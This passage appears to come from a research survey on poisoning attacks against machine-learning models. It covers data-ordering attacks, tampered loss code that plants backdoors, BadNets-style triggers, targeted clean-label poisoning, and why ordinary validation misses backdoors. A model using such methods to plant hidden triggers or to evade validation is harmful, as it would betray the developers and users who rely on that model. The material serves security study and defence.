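The tenth client also has to know or guess that the other nine updates will add up to 0.9. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) solve this with their counter-gradient attack. The client calculates the others' total from the previous round, as described earlier, assumes the total will stay the same, and chooses its own update based on that.

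They tested the attack on the MNIST handwritten digits, with ten honest users holding 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the model to label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack succeeded when the rule tying users' models to the shared one placed no limit on what a user could send, but failed under a different rule that caps the size of each user's contribution.

A client that flips the labels on its own data and then trains as instructed also sends a harmful update, but it has altered only the data.

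### Training dynamics: the order of the examples

Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient for each short step from a small batch of examples. One pass through all the data is an epoch. Because each step starts where the last one ended, the result depends on the order of the batches.

In the earlier one-number model, suppose *w* starts at 0 and each step moves it halfway toward the current example. The examples are 0 and 10. If 0 comes first, *w* stays at 0 and then moves to 5. If 10 comes first, *w* moves to 5 and then back to 2.5, even though the data is the same.

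Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, start from an expansion that separates the part of training that depends on order. After *N* batches,

$$w_{N+1} = w_1 - \eta \sum_{j} \nabla L_j(w_1) + \eta^2 \sum_{j} \sum_{k<j} \nabla^2 L_j(w_1)\, \nabla L_k(w_1) + \dots$$

where *L*ⱼ is the loss on the *j*th batch, ∇ its gradient, ∇² the rate at which that gradient changes, and η the step size. The first sum is the same in any order. The second depends on which batch came before which. In the toy case, with squared loss and η = 1/4, the terms up to the first sum give 5 for both orders, and the second sum contributes 0 or −2.5.

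With random batches, the gradient of each batch equals the gradient of the whole dataset on average, so the errors tend to cancel. In the study, the attacker removes this randomness by intercepting data between storage and the training program, for instance in the software that reads files from disk. During the first epoch, the attacker passes the data along unchanged and uses it to train a surrogate model. After that, the attacker ranks examples by the surrogate's loss and supplies them in a chosen order, such as from lowest loss to highest.

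Shumailov and colleagues tried this in two ways. Batch reordering changes only the sequence of the batches, while reshuffling also moves individual examples between batches. They attacked two image classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and one for CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and a news classifier. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with a range over four orderings.

| Dataset | No attack | Batches reordered | Examples reshuffled |
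|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5 | 78.2–79.7 | 26.1–31.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6 | 51.5–54.0 | 18.0–31.4 |
| AG News | 90.9 | 90.4–91.8 | 56.5–89.2 |

The reshuffling figures understate the damage to the image classifiers because they come from each model's best epoch. That was the first epoch, when the attacker was only observing and not yet reshuffling. In almost all later epochs, the classifiers did little better than guessing.

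Changing only the order of batches may do less harm than the reordering figures suggest. In the main experiments, the attacker reused the data collected in the first epoch. When the data was newly sampled every epoch, batch reordering lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by at most 1.64 points. Reshuffling examples across batches in that setting still reduced accuracy to 35 percent with one ordering and 11 percent with another. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from filling batches with unrepresentative examples.

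A short attack can also have a lasting effect. When the researchers reordered a CIFAR-10 model's batches from low to high loss during epoch 10 only, the model was still about 3 percent behind at epoch 100.

They also planted backdoors using only clean images. The attacker calculates the gradient that a batch of images carrying the trigger would produce, then searches the training set for ordinary images whose combined gradient is similar. The model learns to respond to a trigger that never appeared in its training data. This goes beyond reordering because the attacker repeats some images and leaves others out, but every image and label is genuine.

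Shumailov and colleagues report that, with batches of 32, a flag-like trigger worked 91 percent of the time for a white-box attacker and 56 percent for one using a surrogate model. With batches of 128, the rates were 69 and 68 percent. Ordinary data poisoning with the same trigger reached 99 percent. The white-box and surrogate rates also varied widely with the attacker's target class, with standard deviations of 13 to 21 points. Another trigger, made of nine white lines, worked at most 34 percent of the time, where guessing would give about 10 percent.

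Li and colleagues tested a narrower white-box attack, in which the attacker puts a few examples first in the training order. These examples are meant to push down the weights of one layer so that the layer's units stop responding. Putting 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images first lowered accuracy after five epochs from 95.93 to 95.04 percent. Chance may explain part of the drop, because they ran each setting only once and moving 20 images lowered accuracy more than moving 50 (0.54 points against 0.26).

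Guarantees against poisoning can also depend on whether the attacker can reorder the training data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes that a white-box attacker can alter or replace examples, but that each poisoned example keeps the original's place in every batch. A certificate based on this assumption does not cover an attacker who can rearrange the data.

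### Training dynamics: the loss

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) studies an attacker who tampers with the code that computes the loss. Developers take much of their training code from open-source projects, and the tests in three popular repositories checked only the shape of the loss, not its value.

The altered code computes the normal loss on each batch. It then makes copies of some inputs, adds the trigger, gives them the attacker's label and computes a second loss on those. It returns a weighted sum:

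$$\ell = \alpha_0\, \ell_{\text{main}} + \alpha_1\, \ell_{\text{backdoor}}$$

The rest of the program lowers this number as usual, so the model learns both tasks. The attacker cannot fix the two coefficients beforehand, because good values depend on data and a model the attacker never sees. The code calculates them during training, choosing non-negative values that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as small as possible. In a test on two-digit numbers with two backdoors, this gave 96.0 percent accuracy on the main task, compared with 94.5 percent for fixed coefficients.

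A model trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, had 65.3 percent accuracy with or without the attack. The attack raised the share of triggered images that the model classified as "hen", the attacker's choice, from 0 to 99 percent. The researchers also backdoored a film-review classifier to rate any review mentioning the director Ed Wood as positive. It did so 98 percent of the time, up from 53 percent, while its overall accuracy fell only from 91.4 to 91.3 percent. The attack was less successful on a harder task, in which a model for counting faces learned to identify four chosen people with 62 percent accuracy.

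*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) lists code poisoning as a separate type of attack. It fits imperfectly under training dynamics because the code creates poisoned examples while training runs. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) describes a similar case in which the attacker compromises a data augmentation library, the software that crops or flips images just before training. The library adds triggers to images in memory, and the stored dataset stays clean.

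The augmentation library replaces the original examples with altered ones before they reach the model, so that attack is data poisoning, whereas Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code leaves the examples intact and adds a term to the loss, so theirs is a training-dynamics attack. The distinction is slight, and an analyst should record that the attacker got in through the code in both cases.

### Can one kind of attack do the work of another?

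A client that trains on poisoned data sends a poisoned update, so model poisoning can achieve anything that data poisoning can. It is harder to determine whether an attacker who can only submit data can match one who sends arbitrary updates.

In the ten-client example, suppose each client computes its update as one tenth of the distance from the current weight, 0, to the average of its examples. Honest clients whose examples average 1 then send +0.1. A malicious client that has to follow this procedure can still send −1.9 if it can submit examples averaging −19. If the system rejects any example below −5, the malicious client's lowest possible update is −0.5, and the ten updates average +0.04 instead of −0.1.

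Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, poisoned data can do as much as poisoned updates. Their setting is personalised federated learning, in which each user has a local model and a penalty keeps it close to a shared one. They assume that the users' losses are convex, which rules out separate valleys in which training could get stuck. They also assume that a user who supplies enough honest data will end up with the local model that the data reflects. Then, for any model the attacker might want the group to learn, the following two statements are equivalent:

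- The attacker can send a sequence of gradients that settles down and brings the shared model to the desired one.
- The attacker can bring the shared model as close as they like to the desired one by submitting a dataset.

The proof uses an intermediate attack in which the attacker reports the same false local model in every round. If the malicious gradients converge, some fixed local model produces nearly the limiting gradient. The attacker can then label many inputs with this model's answers, and the system will learn the model from that data.

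The theorem shows what an attacker can achieve with data, but not how many examples it takes or how large they must be. For linear regression, the researchers show that a single example is enough. But its input grows in proportion to the number of users, and its label grows with the square of that number, so a basic outlier check could catch it. If the attacker keeps the inputs to an ordinary size, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of users.

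In the MNIST experiment, 2,000 poison images alongside 60,000 honest ones made the shared model misread every digit in the way the attacker planned. The poison images had pixel values outside the normal range, and an attack limited to valid pixel values needed many more images.

*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) says the theorem proves that the two types of attack "are in fact equivalent", but omits the condition that the loss be convex, which most neural networks do not meet. Farhadkhani and colleagues add that swapping two neurons, together with their connections, changes the weights but not what the network computes, so it is unclear which weights a user's data reflects. Their theory covers a network only if all layers except the last are fixed, and the attacker must then be able to produce inputs with whatever features the attack requires.

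Wassim Bouaziz, Nicolas Usunier and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi tested full neural networks in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, published in a journal in December 2025. At every training step, their attacker calculates a harmful gradient and searches for images whose gradients are close to it. A perfect match may not exist because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a typical network has weights.

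When the attacker sent gradients directly and the victim averaged them, an attacker who supplied 1 percent of each batch cut accuracy to about 10 percent, the level of guessing. This happened with both plain SGD and Adam, a common variant that rescales each step. The attacks that used images were less reliable. With SGD and 1 percent poison, the strongest image attack made three of four training runs diverge, while two others at most slowed training slightly. With Adam, no image attack destroyed the model. The model reached its best validation accuracy of 67.1 percent in epoch 4 without poison, but with one attack at 20 percent poison, it took until epoch 34 to reach 61.2 percent.

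Poisoned data can sometimes harm a neural network as much as poisoned updates, but less reliably. The researchers also call their set-up, in which the attacker is in constant contact with the model, impractical for now.

Li and colleagues tested a more ordinary data poisoning attack, in which the attacker adds images once to a dataset that the victim then shuffles. They made the images by a similar search, starting from a model whose units they had damaged through ordering or by rearranging weights. In most settings, 200 images with the same label reduced MNIST accuracy from about 96 percent to between 86 and 88 percent. Neither images labelled "9" nor a mix of 2,000 images with all ten labels caused lasting harm. These results also come from single runs.

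Li and colleagues used data poisoning to reproduce the effects of ordering and weight tampering, and Shumailov and colleagues used ordering to imitate data poisoning. Classifying attacks by target therefore shows what the attacker altered, which determines what access the attacker needs and where a defender should look, but it does not separate attacks by the harm they can cause.

### How target and knowledge constrain each other

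Access to one part of a system usually reveals something about that part. An attacker who can overwrite a weights file can normally read it too, and a federated client receives the current weights so it can compute its update. Model poisoning by someone who knows nothing about the model is therefore rare. An attacker can overwrite the file with random numbers or send a huge random update without knowing the weights, but could usually have read them first. Access to the weights does not reveal the training data, so a model poisoner is often gray-box.

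Data poisoning allows the widest range of attacker knowledge. The page editor knows nothing about the model, while the attacker in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* knows the clean data, the architecture and the training scheme.

An attacker can manipulate training dynamics without seeing the model. Shumailov and colleagues call their surrogate-based ordering attack black-box because the attacker has no access to the model and no prior knowledge of the data. But the attacker sees the training data during the first epoch and trains the surrogate on it. An attacker who holds the victim's training data is gray-box, so this one moves from black-box to gray-box before the attack itself begins.

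In loss tampering, the malicious code can use the model, the batch and the labels while it runs, but it sends nothing back to the attacker. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker knows the task, the likely architectures and the general kind of data, all of which an outsider could guess. If the training code is open-source, this attacker is black-box, even though the attack changes the loss used throughout training.

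| Attacker | What they alter | What they know | Knowledge level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor of a public page | training text | nothing inside the system | black-box |
| Federated client | its update | architecture, current weights, its own data | gray-box |
| Shumailov and colleagues, surrogate version | order of examples | training data, after the first epoch | gray-box |
| Li and colleagues, ordering attack | order of examples | model, loss and training data | white-box |
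| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | loss code | task, likely architectures, kind of data | black-box |

Attacker knowledge and manipulation target are linked, so a comparison of white-box and black-box attacks can easily become a comparison of targets. If the white-box group contains many attackers who send updates and the black-box group contains mostly attackers who submit data, the white-box group may do more damage because of what it can alter. An experiment has to keep the target fixed to isolate the effect of knowledge, as Shumailov and colleagues did when they ran the same backdoor attack with and without access to the victim's model.

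## What the attacker wants: untargeted or targeted harm

Two attackers may know the same things about a spam filter and send it the same number of poisoned e-mails, yet want different results. One may want the filter to make so many mistakes that its owner switches it off. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants the filter to block one competitor's e-mail without ruining the filter, since that could alert its owner.

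### Three objectives

In the two-level formulation, the attacker chooses poison that makes *A*(*w*\*) as large as possible, where *w*\* is the trained model. The attacker's intent determines *A*. An untargeted attacker wants a high loss on ordinary inputs:

$$A_{\text{untargeted}}(w^*) = L(w^*;\, V)$$

*V* is a set of ordinary inputs with correct labels, and *L* is the average loss on them. Ideally *V* would contain every input the model will receive, but the attacker rarely has such a set. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) uses a validation set instead.

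A targeted attacker wants the model to give a chosen input *x*ₜ the wrong label *y*ₚ:

$$A_{\text{targeted}}(w^*) = -\,\ell(w^*;\, x_t, y_p), \quad \text{with other predictions unchanged}$$

Here ℓ is the loss on a single example. The minus sign is there because a low loss on the wrong label means the attack has worked. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* includes the condition about other predictions in its description of the attacker's goal but not in its formula. The attacker usually doesn't need to enforce that condition, because if 99 percent of the training examples are clean, the victim's ordinary training will keep most other predictions correct.

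A backdoor attacker wants the wrong label on any input that contains the trigger:

$$A_{\text{backdoor}}(w^*) = -\,L(w^*;\, T(V)), \quad \text{with } \text{accuracy}(w^*;\, V) \ge a^*$$

*T*(*V*) is the same set of inputs after the attacker has added the trigger to each and replaced its label with the wrong one. The threshold *a*\* comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), in which a customer outsources training and accepts the returned model only if its accuracy on held-out examples is at least *a*\*.

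"Targeted" also has a narrower meaning in some papers. Gu and colleagues call a backdoor targeted if the attacker specifies the wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer on a triggered input is enough. The intent axis classifies attacks by which inputs go wrong, so both kinds of backdoor count as targeted.

### Availability, integrity and the place of backdoors

Zhao and colleagues equate untargeted attacks with Barreno's availability attacks, and count both targeted attacks and backdoors as integrity attacks. This mapping works well when the harm consists of wrong answers, but less well for sponge poisoning, which slows a model without changing its accuracy. Sponge poisoning is an attack on availability, yet the untargeted objective above would not measure this harm.

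Many authors, including Zhao and colleagues, list backdoors as a third class beside untargeted and targeted attacks. Lu and colleagues point out that a backdoor attacker needs access to both the training data and the input the model is meant to get wrong. The retailer, for example, cannot use a backdoor because it cannot add a trigger to a competitor's e-mail. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* leaves backdoors out of its experiments because their difficulty depends largely on the trigger, whereas the difficulty of other targeted attacks depends on the chosen input.

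Both are good reasons to study backdoors separately, but they concern the attacker's capability and the difficulty of the attack. The intent is the same as in other targeted attacks, which is to make the model fail on some inputs while otherwise appearing normal. A backdoor is therefore better treated as a kind of targeted attack, but one where the attacker does not have to pick the inputs before training and can add the trigger to new ones for as long as the model is in use.

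### An untargeted attack on neural networks

Lu and colleagues set out to lower the accuracy of neural networks, which earlier untargeted attacks had barely managed. They treat poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the victim responds by training. To improve the poison, the attacker has to know how the finished model would shift if the poison changed slightly. They calculate this from

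$$\frac{dA}{dP} = -\,\nabla^2_{Pw} L_{\text{train}} \left(\nabla^2_{ww} L_{\text{train}}\right)^{-1} \nabla_w L(w;\, V)$$

The first factor is how a change in the poison pushes the weights. The middle factor converts that push into a movement of the weights by accounting for how steeply the training loss rises around its minimum. The last factor is the effect of the weights on the validation loss.

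The formula gives the correct result for the averaging model from the first section, which has nine clean examples and one poison example *p*. The training loss is the sum of the examples' squared distances from *w*, so the first factor is −2 and the quantity to invert is 2 × 10 = 20. Raising *p* by 1 therefore moves the trained model by 2/20, or 0.1, as it should when the model is the average of ten numbers.

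In the experiments, the attacker knew the training data, the model and the training procedure, and added poison images equal to 3 percent of the training set. The poison images kept their original labels. The table gives test accuracy in percent and includes a simple attack that has the same budget but only changes labels. A convolutional network scans an image for local patterns, and ResNet-18 is a deep convolutional network.

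| Victim model | No attack | Labels flipped | Lu and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35 | 90.83 | 89.56 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04 | 97.99 | 96.54 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13 | 99.12 | 98.02 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44 | 68.99 | 65.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 94.79 | 89.41 |

False labels barely reduced the neural networks' accuracy. Even when the attacker added as many falsely labelled images as there were clean ones, the two MNIST networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points. The optimised attack did more damage, but when the attacker added very large amounts of poison, the accuracy loss was much smaller than the share of poison. Lu and colleagues had hoped for a loss far larger than that share.

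Their attack still clearly improved on the back-gradient method of Muñoz-González and colleagues. On the three-layer network, it caused a loss of 1.50 points in 15 hours, while the older method took 239 hours to cause a loss of 0.37. Li and colleagues' 2026 attack, described earlier, usually did more damage with only 200 added images, a third of one percent of the training set. MNIST networks may be less resilient than the 2022 figures suggest, although Li and colleagues' results come from single runs on a different network.

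### A targeted attack: Poison Frogs

Shafahi and colleagues introduced feature collision, the method used in the previous section's example of the dog and fish photographs. The attacker knows the model and its weights but not the training data, so gray-box is a better label for the attack than white-box, the label Zhao and colleagues use.

The victim in the main experiment took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer to separate dogs from fish, using 1,800 photographs. The attacker added one poison image. Shafahi and colleagues repeated this 1,099 times with a different target each time, and the attack worked every time. The model's accuracy on other photographs was 99.5 percent before the attack and fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and never by more than 0.4.

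The attack succeeded every time partly because the victim's last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100 percent success rate is not generally possible.

When the victim retrained every layer of a smaller CIFAR-10 network, a single poison image no longer worked. In one trial, the attacker used a frog photograph whose features matched those of an aeroplane. Retraining changed the early layers so that the poison's features again resembled those of other frogs, while the aeroplane's features stayed close to those of other aeroplanes. With about 50 poison images and a technique called watermarking, the attack worked up to 60 percent of the time.

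Later attacks removed some of these restrictions. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks that the victim trains from scratch. It approximates the two-level problem instead of matching features. Feature collision has been less effective outside its original set-up. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* tested it on a ten-class task in which the victim again trained only the last layer. With a 1 percent budget, it succeeded on 28.4 percent of the easiest targets and 1.2 percent of the hardest. A newer method, bullseye polytope, succeeded on 94.7 and 49.8 percent of these targets.

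### A backdoor: BadNets

In *BadNets*, the customer sends the training data and a description of the network to an outside trainer, who is the attacker. The trainer may add or relabel examples, change the training settings or even set weights by hand. This threat model doesn't limit how much data the attacker can poison, because the customer inspects only the finished network. The customer has specified the architecture, so the trainer cannot attach a separate trigger detector, and the network's ordinary weights must both recognise the trigger and do the customer's task.

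Gu and colleagues trained a detector of United States traffic signs to misclassify stop signs bearing a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, as speed limit signs. Its accuracy on signs without a sticker fell by less than 1 percent. They then retrained the network on Swedish signs, as a customer might after downloading it. The backdoor partly survived, lowering accuracy on Swedish signs with the sticker by 25 percent on average.

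Later backdoor attackers needed much less control than the BadNets trainer. Shafahi and colleagues cite a 2017 attack by Chen and colleagues that used only about 50 training examples. According to Zhao and colleagues, that attacker had no direct access to the model. Other researchers have since planted backdoors without changing labels, or with triggers that vary between inputs.

### What ordinary validation measures

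An untargeted attacker tries to raise the loss on ordinary inputs. Validation measures performance on the same kind of inputs, so a more successful attack produces a worse validation result. A targeted attack on one input changes a single prediction, which changes accuracy on a test set of 2,000 examples by 0.05 percentage points, and only if the set includes that input. A backdoor mainly changes predictions on inputs that contain the trigger, so accuracy on a validation set without the trigger usually falls only a little.

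Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the two effects on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They trained three older kinds of classifier on 8,000 images and tested them on 2,000 clean ones. For the untargeted attack, they gave randomly chosen training images random wrong labels. For the backdoor, they put a small white square in the corner of randomly chosen images and relabelled them as class 0. The table shows the results with 20 percent of the training images poisoned. The middle columns give the loss of accuracy in percentage points, and the last gives the percentage of test images from other classes that the model assigned to class 0 when they carried the square.

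| Dataset and model | Loss from label flips | Loss from backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 7.05 | 0.25 | 98.8 |
| MNIST, linear support vector machine | 4.95 | 1.15 | 99.6 |
| MNIST, random forest | 0.75 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 5.00 | 0.95 | 98.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 6.00 | 3.30 | 99.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100 |

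For logistic regression on MNIST, the label flips caused 141 extra mistakes in 2,000 predictions, while the backdoor caused five. Poisoning fewer images made the backdoor only slightly less reliable. With 5 percent of the images poisoned, it still worked at least 96.7 percent of the time on every model.

However, the contrast depends on the model. The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one point to label flips at every budget. Validation would not have revealed that attack, but the attack did little damage. The support vector machine lost 3.3 points to the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, which a careful developer might notice. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Their targeted attack was a backdoor, so the experiment does not cover attacks on a single unaltered input.

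A developer can also miss a damaging untargeted attack. Lu and colleagues' attack lowered the MNIST convolutional network's accuracy from 99.13 to 98.02 percent, more than doubling its error rate. A developer with no clean model for comparison would probably find 98 percent acceptable. Validation therefore exposes an untargeted attack only if accuracy drops by more than the developer would attribute to ordinary variation.

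The validation examples must also be clean. Suppose a developer validates a model on part of a dataset that contains Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor. Some validation images will carry the white square and the label "0", so the developer will count the model's "0" predictions on those images as correct.

### How success varies between targets

Researchers usually pick targets at random and report the average success rate. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (revised September 2026) argues that this average hides large differences between targets. The researchers took 100 test images of planes from CIFAR-10 and tried to make a ResNet-18 misclassify each image as each of the nine other classes. They used gradient matching, in which the attacker designs the poison to push the weights in the direction that would make the model misclassify the target. The attacker had white-box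 knowledge and a poisoning budget of 1 percent, and the researchers ran each of the 900 attacks eight times.

The average success rate was 78.94 percent. But 58.67 percent of the attacks worked in all eight runs, and 17.44 percent worked less than 40 percent of the time.

The researchers' main predictor of these differences needs only clean training runs. They trained the model 100 times from different random starting weights, for 40 epochs each, and recorded the share of all 4,000 epochs in which it classified a given image correctly, which they call ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). The model learns high-EPA images early and reliably. Among planes, attacks worked 47.28 percent of the time on the 50 images with the highest EPA and 93.83 percent of the time on the 50 with the lowest.

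Part of this gap may come from images that the clean model already misclassifies. In a later analysis covering all ten classes, the researchers removed 1,135 of 9,000 image-label pairs because a clean model already gave the image that label, so the attack would have succeeded trivially. They do not report removing such pairs from the EPA comparison. These pairs can explain only a little of the gap, though. If a quarter of the attacks in the low-EPA group had succeeded trivially, the rest would still have worked about 92 percent of the time.

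EPA separates the extremes better than it ranks ordinary images. For 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. For bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.511. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, EPA did not predict success consistently. In one test, attacks worked more often on the images with the highest EPA (65.6 percent) than on those with the lowest (25.0 percent). The researchers suspect that the model had too few images per class to learn the classes well.

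The wrong label also matters. Attacks on birds worked 84 percent of the time for the easiest label and 60 percent for the hardest. EPA is the same for every label, so the researchers propose a separate measure, the poisoning distance:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\, w_c - \eta\, g) = y_p\}$$

Here *f* gives the model's prediction, *w*_c are the clean model's weights and *g* is the gradient of the loss for the target with the wrong label. The distance δ is the smallest single step that makes the model give *x*ₜ the label *y*ₚ. A longer step should mean a harder attack. The hardest label had a larger average δ than the easiest in eight of the ten classes, but the averages were close compared with the spread between images.

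A bigger budget does not always make up for a difficult target. Raising the budget from 1 to 5 percent increased the success rate for ten high-EPA images only from 63.8 to 72.5 percent. For ten low-EPA images, the rate was already 70 percent at a budget of 0.1 percent.

The researchers recommend testing attacks on the hardest targets, which they call worst-case evaluation, but this is the worst case only for the attacker. A defender is most at risk when the target is easy, and an attacker who can choose among many inputs will look for an easy one. The high average is misleading mainly when the attacker needs one particular input to go wrong, as the retailer does.

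### One class, one group and fairness

Many attacks aim at more than one input but not at all of them. Zhao and colleagues list attacks on every example of one class, and they count as targeted Jagielski and colleagues' attack on a subpopulation, a group of inputs with something in common. In both cases the attacker selects the inputs and tries to leave the rest unaffected, so "targeted" is the right label.

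These attacks can still show up in validation. Gu and colleagues discuss an attack in which poisoning 10 percent of the training data caused a 99 percent error rate on one class, and expect validation to expose it. Suppose a model is 95 percent accurate on each of ten equally common classes, and an attack makes it wrong on every example of one class. Overall accuracy falls to 85.5 percent. If the attack instead affects a group that makes up 1 percent of inputs, accuracy falls only to 94.05 percent. A developer who measures accuracy separately for each class or group has a better chance of noticing such attacks, but has to think of the right group to measure.

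Robustness attacks, as Zhao and colleagues describe them, leave accuracy on clean inputs intact but make the model easier to fool with altered ones. The harm is closer to untargeted because it weakens the model in general rather than on a chosen input. Ordinary validation misses it because the validation inputs are unaltered.

Fairness attacks are the hardest to classify as untargeted or targeted. Demographic parity, a common measure of fairness, requires a model to give favourable decisions to different groups at the same rate. Suppose a lender's model assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 600 in each group deserve a loan. The model makes 100 mistakes per group, half of them wrong approvals and half wrong refusals, so it approves 600 in each. An attacker then makes all 100 mistakes in one group wrong approvals and all 100 in the other wrong refusals. The model now approves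 700 applicants from one group and 500 from the other, but its accuracy is still 90 percent in both.

In this example, the attacker has chosen the groups but does not care which individuals the model misjudges. The attack is targeted in that it favours one group and leaves overall accuracy unchanged. However, its objective is a gap between two rates, which none of the three formulas contains. Zhao and colleagues put fairness under "impact", a heading separate from the attacker's goal, so an attack can be classified under both. They cite Un-Fair Trojan, which uses a trigger to produce unfair decisions. They also cite a method by Van and colleagues that lets the attacker shift the emphasis between unfairness and lower accuracy, so fairness attacks and untargeted attacks differ by degree.

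### Whether a black-box attacker can choose a target

*Adversarial Attack Types* (Maaroof, 2025), an open textbook chapter that credits a review by Paracha and colleagues, argues that black-box attacks are untargeted because an attacker who does not know the victim's model cannot exploit it with a specific attack. If this were right, the knowledge and intent axes would overlap, and keeping a model secret would protect it from targeted poisoning.

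The reasoning does not account for the victim's own training, which teaches the model the association in the poisoned data, so the attacker does not have to find an existing weakness. Khan and Abusaqer stamped the same square on randomly chosen images without using any information about the classifiers, and the backdoor worked on all three. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's black-box attack through the loss code also planted a reliable backdoor in an ImageNet model.

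The claim is better supported for targeted attacks that use neither a trigger nor false labels. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) reports that researchers had until then demonstrated these attacks only with full knowledge of the victim's model, and it presents poison designed to transfer to image classifiers unknown to the attacker. Such attacks are still less effective without inside knowledge. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* tests only white-box attackers, citing the "severe performance drop" with surrogate models.

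Untargeted attackers can lose just as much effectiveness when they don't know the model. Lu and colleagues' poison lowered the MNIST convolutional network's accuracy by 1.11 points when they prepared it on the network itself, but by only 0.27 points when they prepared it on a logistic regression model. Flipping labels requires no knowledge of the model, but it lowered that network's accuracy by only 0.01 points. An outsider may therefore find it easier to plant a backdoor in a neural network than to lower its overall accuracy, which is the reverse of what the textbook implies.

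## How knowledge turns into impact

Lu and colleagues' poison worked much better when they prepared it on the victim's own network, while Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor needed no information about the model. How much knowledge helps therefore depends on how the attacker uses it. In an optimised attack, they use it to calculate how each change to the poison will affect the trained model.

### What full knowledge lets an attacker calculate

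Suppose a white-box attacker has one poison image and wants to know which small change to it would raise the victim's validation loss the most. In the averaging model, the effect of moving the poison was a single number, 0.1. An image has hundreds of pixels, and the attacker needs one such number for each. Together, these numbers form a gradient, which gives the direction of the most harmful small change. The attacker moves the image a little in that direction, recomputes the trained model and repeats.

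The formula given earlier for Lu and colleagues' attack produces this gradient, but it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that the memory needed grows with the square of the number of weights, and the time with the cube. One network they attacked is small by current standards, with more than 450,000 weights, but its matrix would have over 200 billion entries. The formula also assumes that training reaches an exact minimum, which rarely happens with neural networks.

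Attackers can reduce the computation in two ways. They can estimate the inverse's effect on the gradient of the validation loss, which is all they need, without writing out the matrix. They can also cut training short and calculate how the poison has affected the weights up to that point. Muñoz-González and colleagues cut training to between 60 and 200 steps in their main experiments. Retracing those steps in reverse avoids storing every intermediate set of weights, and the running time grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

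The averaging model shows why a short training run can be enough. Suppose each step moves *w* halfway toward the average of the ten examples. Raising the poison by 1 then moves *w* by 0.05 after one step, 0.0875 after three and about 0.097 after five, which is close to the final 0.1. The approximation is rougher for a neural network, where a small change in the data can produce quite different weights.

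Even with this calculation, an attacker may achieve little. In a spam-filtering test by Muñoz-González and colleagues, a white-box attacker who controlled 15 percent of the training data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30 percent and that of a small neural network to 25 percent. But when they tried ten poison images on the larger network, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, its error hardly rose. The same number of poison images raised the error of a logistic regression model from 2 to 4.3 percent.

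### How much of an attack transfers

An attacker who cannot inspect the victim's model calculates the gradient on a surrogate. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived how much of the effect carries over to the victim. Let *g*ᵥ be the gradient of the victim's validation loss with respect to the poison example, and *g*ₛ the same gradient for the surrogate. If the attacker changes the example by a small amount δ, the victim's loss rises by approximately

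$$\Delta A \approx \delta \cdot g_v$$

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. The attacker does not know *g*ᵥ, so they make a change of size *e* in the surrogate's direction, which is δ = *e* *g*ₛ / ‖*g*ₛ‖. The double bars denote a gradient's length. Substituting this into the first formula gives

$$\Delta A \approx e\, \frac{g_s \cdot g_v}{\lVert g_s \rVert} = e\, \lVert g_v \rVert \cos\theta$$

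where θ is the angle between the two gradients. For a white-box attacker, the gradients are the same, so the cosine is 1 and the gain is *e*‖*g*ᵥ‖, the most that any change of size *e* can achieve.

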